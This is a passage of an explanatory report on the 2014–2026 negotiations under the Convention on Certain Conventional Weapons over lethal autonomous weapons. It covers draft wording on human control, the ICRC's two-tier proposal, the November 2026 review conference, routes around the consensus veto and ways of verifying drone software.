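A military power that expects to use a weapon has a reason to veto a protocol restricting it, even though it could decline to join. Protocols put pressure on countries that never join. Critics can judge a government's conduct against the rules, and allies that have joined may refuse to take part in operations that break them.

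The consensus rule keeps the countries that build these weapons in the talks. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel are all parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers shows that they can agree on a ban, at least for a weapon that armies can easily do without.

### From informal meetings to a drafting mandate

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At their 2016 review conference, they set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which any party could join. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. These affirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but they are not binding and do not ban any particular weapon.

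The next review conference, in December 2021, failed to agree to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. By then 40 countries wanted new law, although China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but few countries supported it. Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing law applies. The parties settled on ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

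In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task: to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft possible rules without deciding whether they would become a treaty, a political declaration or something else. Its chair, the Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, noted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, published by the Government of the Netherlands, that this was the group's first three-year mandate. The parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025.

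In den Bosch introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of comments. Thirty days of formal meetings over three years was little time for such a contested subject, and most of the bargaining took place informally between sessions. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

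WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that just over 40 countries wanted to negotiate on the basis of the text when the March 2026 session opened, and more than 70 did by the end of the week, after a group of African countries joined the call.

### Votes in New York and appeals from the UN and the Red Cross

On 2 December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind governments, and the United States did not vote against this one even though it was resisting a binding treaty in Geneva. The vote is therefore poor evidence of how many countries would accept binding rules.

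The resolution led to the Assembly's first meeting on the subject, in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended. Delegates could discuss policing and human rights, which the Geneva talks mostly leave out because the CCW is about armed conflict. Many called for a treaty, and most of those wanted a strict ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable. The meeting was a consultation and did not produce a draft.

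UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric first jointly asked governments in October 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026. They repeated the call in New York, describing the weapons as "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". In March 2026, In den Bosch told Reuters that, realistically, governments would miss the deadline, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

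The two leaders renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, asking governments to use the November review conference to "move to negotiate a legally binding instrument". In 2023 they had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the fourth year running. Stop Killer Robots counts 163 countries in favour. The Red Cross described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. The vote put more pressure on the Geneva conference three weeks later but could not change the conference's rules.

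### Two tiers, as the Red Cross would draw them

The Red Cross proposes a two-tier approach. Governments would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" people, which would include software trained to recognise a walking soldier's shape or body heat.

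The ICRC gives several reasons. It finds it hard to imagine such a weapon being used in realistic combat without significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects anti-personnel weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals, as other weapons have.

The ICRC would allow the remaining weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. It gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A weapon programmed to attack the bus may strike after it has become a civilian object again.

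The ban would therefore cover the quadcopters reportedly used near Bakhmut, but not Harpy. A drone that searches for propane tanks, as the one in Zaporizhzhia apparently did, would be illegal under the second tier regardless of who owned the tanks.

A harder case is a drone that homes in on the radio signal of an enemy drone pilot. STM's 2025 version of the Kargu does this under an operator's control. If a later version attacked by itself, its maker could say that it targets a transmitter rather than a person. The words "otherwise represents" may well cover it, since the signal is mainly useful for locating the pilot, but governments would probably argue about this, and about a drone that attacks trucks to kill their drivers.

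Armies would give up more under the ban than under the limits on equipment. Much of the fighting in Ukraine is against soldiers on foot, and an army short of pilots would like drones that can find those soldiers without a pilot. The ICRC's concern about surrender still seems justified for current recognition software, and armies could continue to use piloted drones against infantry.

### The draft's wording on human control

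The main provision in the expert group's rolling text of December 2025 is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. The draft also lists measures that states "should" take. This table applies these measures to the two kinds of drone.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Drone that dives onto a truck its operator marked | Drone that searches a box on a map for armoured vehicles |
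|---|---|---|
| Does the draft cover the drone? | No, if it cannot also find targets by itself | Yes |
| Limit the types of target | The operator has chosen one truck | Armoured vehicles only |
| Limit area and duration | The last stretch of the flight, up to about a minute | The box, and a set search time |
| Limit the number of attacks | One | One per drone, so a commander must also limit the number of drones |
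| Stop the system from significantly changing its own mission | Little to change | It must not widen the box or add trucks to the list |
| Allow timely deactivation "and/or" build in self-destruction or self-deactivation | Jamming may prevent the operator from stopping it | A timer would be enough, even without a radio link |

A terminal-guidance drone would meet most of these measures even though they do not apply to it. The search drone could meet them all without anyone seeing the vehicle before the attack. Under the draft, people would therefore have to control the conditions of a mission but would not have to approve each target. The strictness of that control would depend on the size of the box and the length of the search, and the draft sets no maximum for either.

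The ten quadcopters had a set search area and a limited number of warheads. But they targeted soldiers, so they would still have failed one measure in the December draft, which allowed autonomous weapons to target only "military objects". By July 2026 the draft no longer included this restriction, and the ICRC regretted its removal.

Several governments disliked the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In 2025 Russia objected that it was subjective and had no general relation to international law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The United States said it was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. Israel also opposed it. Austria and Belgium preferred the stronger word "meaningful".

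The group eventually replaced the earlier wording with "control and human judgment". Because "human" now comes after "control", it no longer clearly applies to both words, and a reader might think that a machine could exercise the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text explains that humans exercise the control.

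### The expert group's last week

The group met for the last time under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the ability to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. Much of the week's argument was about when a person counts as having already selected the target.

The draft excluded a system if a person had selected its specific target or group of targets. Ireland called this a loophole, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Irish delegate argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon operates. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. With that change, the draft would probably have covered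 a drone that arrives after the column its operator chose has scattered.

Bangladesh and the Red Cross wanted "group of specific targets" instead of "specific group of targets". Their wording would require a person to choose every vehicle in a column of vehicles, while "specific group of targets" lets the person choose the column and the drone pick a vehicle within it. The chair kept the existing wording. His explanation of it in a meeting is useful but is not part of the text.

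On Thursday, with a day and a half of talks left, the chair removed a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that armies cannot use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that governments already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia wanted some language on transfers. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward.

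The text lost more of its content over the next two days. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version omits design and development, ethical considerations, and the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria said the following week that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

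The July draft called for a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. The removal of that wording matters most for drones that search by camera. Under the July draft, an army would have needed some evidence that its tank-recognition software still worked in snow or smoke. General duties under humanitarian law may imply the same requirement, but they do not make it explicit.

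On Friday evening the chair suspended the meeting and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets delegates work past a deadline. The report's official adoption date is therefore 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

The adopted text characterises autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. It also covers risk reduction and accountability. At a preparatory meeting in September, France said the text preserved the division between prohibitions and regulations, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But France also listed subjects that experts still had to work on, including reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. These gaps matter for drones because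 a software update can turn a terminal guidance system into one that selects targets.

The text formally has two tiers, but its prohibitions mostly repeat what humanitarian law already forbids. It omits the two additions that the ICRC considered most important: a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

### The review conference of November 2026

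Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted the negotiations to take one year. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol, the Ukrainian site LB.ua reports, even though its forces were testing drones that select their own targets.

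Published counts of support differ because they measure different things.

| Number of countries | What they supported | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | The First Committee's resolution | October 2026 |
| 130 | A legally binding instrument, by the coalition's count | August 2026 |
| About 100 | Binding rules within a fairly short time | November 2026 |
| 76, including 70 CCW parties | Moving to negotiations | September 2026 |

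The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. At the September meeting, the American delegation had said that the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when armies must review modified weapons. It wanted a mandate of several years, smaller groups for technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Pentagon policy already permits autonomous weapons after review by senior officials, and a treaty could prohibit them.

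Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It argued that humanitarian law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the November talks. Israel, which developed Harpy, has long argued in Geneva that existing law is adequate and that autonomy could make attacks more precise.

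The argument that existing law is enough works well for a case like Zaporizhzhia, where attacking a civilian petrol station was already illegal and another treaty would probably not have stopped the people who chose the target. The argument is weaker where the law is general. Governments disagree about when an autonomous attack begins, and no rule specifies how long a drone may search. A protocol could settle such questions. The United States and Russia would lose little by accepting one that only repeated existing law, so their resistance probably concerns the specific limits that negotiators might add.

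Other governments looked for a compromise. France wanted negotiations but was ready to accept less. India asked for enough time and warned against stigmatising new technology. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, had said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

The conference was due to end on 20 November but finished early the next morning. The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’* reports that the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate". Yeni Şafak, following a Swiss broadcaster, gives the new word as "develop", probably because of translation.

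Under the compromise, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument. It will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

The change of verb may make little difference to the daily work, since delegates have already been negotiating the wording for three years. It matters more at the end, when the parties will have to decide by consensus, by 2028, whether the text will be binding, and any of them can refuse. The 2021 mandate also used "elaborate", and no treaty followed. This time the parties have at least agreed to produce an instrument, and they start with a text that all of them have accepted.

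The American delegation had already spoken of "the elaboration of an instrument" in September and had asked for a mandate of several years. The result is closer to that request than to the seven countries' proposal.

### Ways around the veto

Article 8 of the CCW lets any party propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all countries. In August, Stop Killer Robots recommended this route if consensus failed, and Panama suggested exploring it in September.

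If all 70 parties that support negotiations voted to start them, they would have five more votes than they need. However, supporting negotiations in principle is easier than voting to start them over the objections of the United States and Russia. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus. Under this procedure, a single country may therefore be unable to stop negotiations from starting but still able to block their result.

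A majority of the General Assembly could open negotiations that end with a vote. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at its negotiating conference, but the Assembly adopted the text a few days later by 154 votes to 3. A treaty from the Assembly could also cover police use, which a CCW protocol would probably leave out. But countries can vote for a treaty without joining it, so the 163 votes in October may not lead to 163 ratifications.

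Willing governments could negotiate a separate treaty among themselves, as they did on landmines after talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to produce a ban. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to draft a ban, and they signed it 14 months later.

Cluster munitions are the closer parallel. In October 2006, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the CCW for a negotiating mandate, in a paper reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. When they did not get it, Norway started talks outside the convention, and governments adopted a ban in May 2008. The ban had 112 parties by 2026, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were also among the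 seven countries that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons, so they already have experience of taking talks outside the CCW.

Many governments would rather keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September that moving them elsewhere could deepen divisions. South Korea and India also argued against competing sets of rules. A breakaway process would give the military powers a reason to ignore the CCW text they have just accepted, although that text does not bind them either.

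### What a treaty without the main military powers could do

The countries most likely to use autonomous weapons in the next few years include Russia, Ukraine, the United States, China, Israel and Turkey. A treaty that none of them joined would have little direct effect on today's wars. Russia, Ukraine and the United States, for example, have not joined the treaty banning cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023.

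Such treaties can still influence countries that don't join, as the United States' reduction of its landmine stockpile suggests. They also influence companies. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them, after years of campaigning and falling orders. A ban on drones that target people might similarly discourage investors and stop manufacturers in member countries from exporting such drones.

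The effect on drones would probably be weaker. A cluster bomb is a specialised product that few firms make, while a search drone can be built from a cheap airframe, a civilian computer and software. Ukraine builds millions of drones itself and could continue without suppliers in treaty countries. It supports a CCW protocol but might not accept a ban that left Russia free to use the weapons.

Countries may also leave a treaty on autonomous weapons, as five of Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty. Threatened countries might be more willing to stay if the treaty banned only autonomous weapons that target people, because they would give up fewer weapons than under a full ban.

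A separate treaty would do the most good if governments adopted it before their armies depended on the weapons. Dozens of countries have no autonomous anti-personnel drones and would lose little by renouncing them. Such a treaty would not protect soldiers or civilians in Ukraine, but it could limit how many armies and police forces buy the weapons later. It would be less attractive if the CCW were likely to produce a binding protocol by 2028 that the major powers would join. Their position in November makes that unlikely, though a weaker political agreement that they respected might also do some good.

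### Checking what the software can do

Inspectors can count landmines and watch an army destroy them, but they would have to examine a drone's software to tell whether it selects its own targets, since the aircraft can look the same either way.

Governments are unlikely to allow that freely. Turkey said in September that nothing in the group's report should require countries to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

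One possible method would reveal less about a drone's software because inspectors would not read the code. A government could register a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each approved version, and inspectors would check whether drones chosen at random carried one of those versions. If 1 per cent of a large stockpile secretly carried a prohibited search mode, inspecting 100 drones would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Inspecting 300 would raise the chance to 95 per cent, almost regardless of the stockpile's exact size.

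The method has serious weaknesses. A hash shows that two programs are identical but not what they do, so some trusted body would still have to test the approved version. A soldier could also load different software from a memory card soon after the inspectors left. Even an inspector who could read the code might find it ambiguous, because a drone that recognises people in order to avoid them needs the same category, "person", as one that attacks them.

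Treaties can exist without inspections. The landmine ban relies mainly on governments' own reports and on outside monitoring, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined that convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. Cheating on a ban on autonomous drones would probably be easier to start, because it may take only a software change, but harder to hide once an army used the drones widely. Enemies recover wreckage, as Ukrainian investigators did around Zaporizhzhia, and soldiers and companies leak information.

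Recorders like those Heyns proposed would provide better evidence after an attack, but the December 2025 draft left investigations to each state's "internal mechanisms". The armed forces that launched a drone could therefore still be the only ones to see its log.
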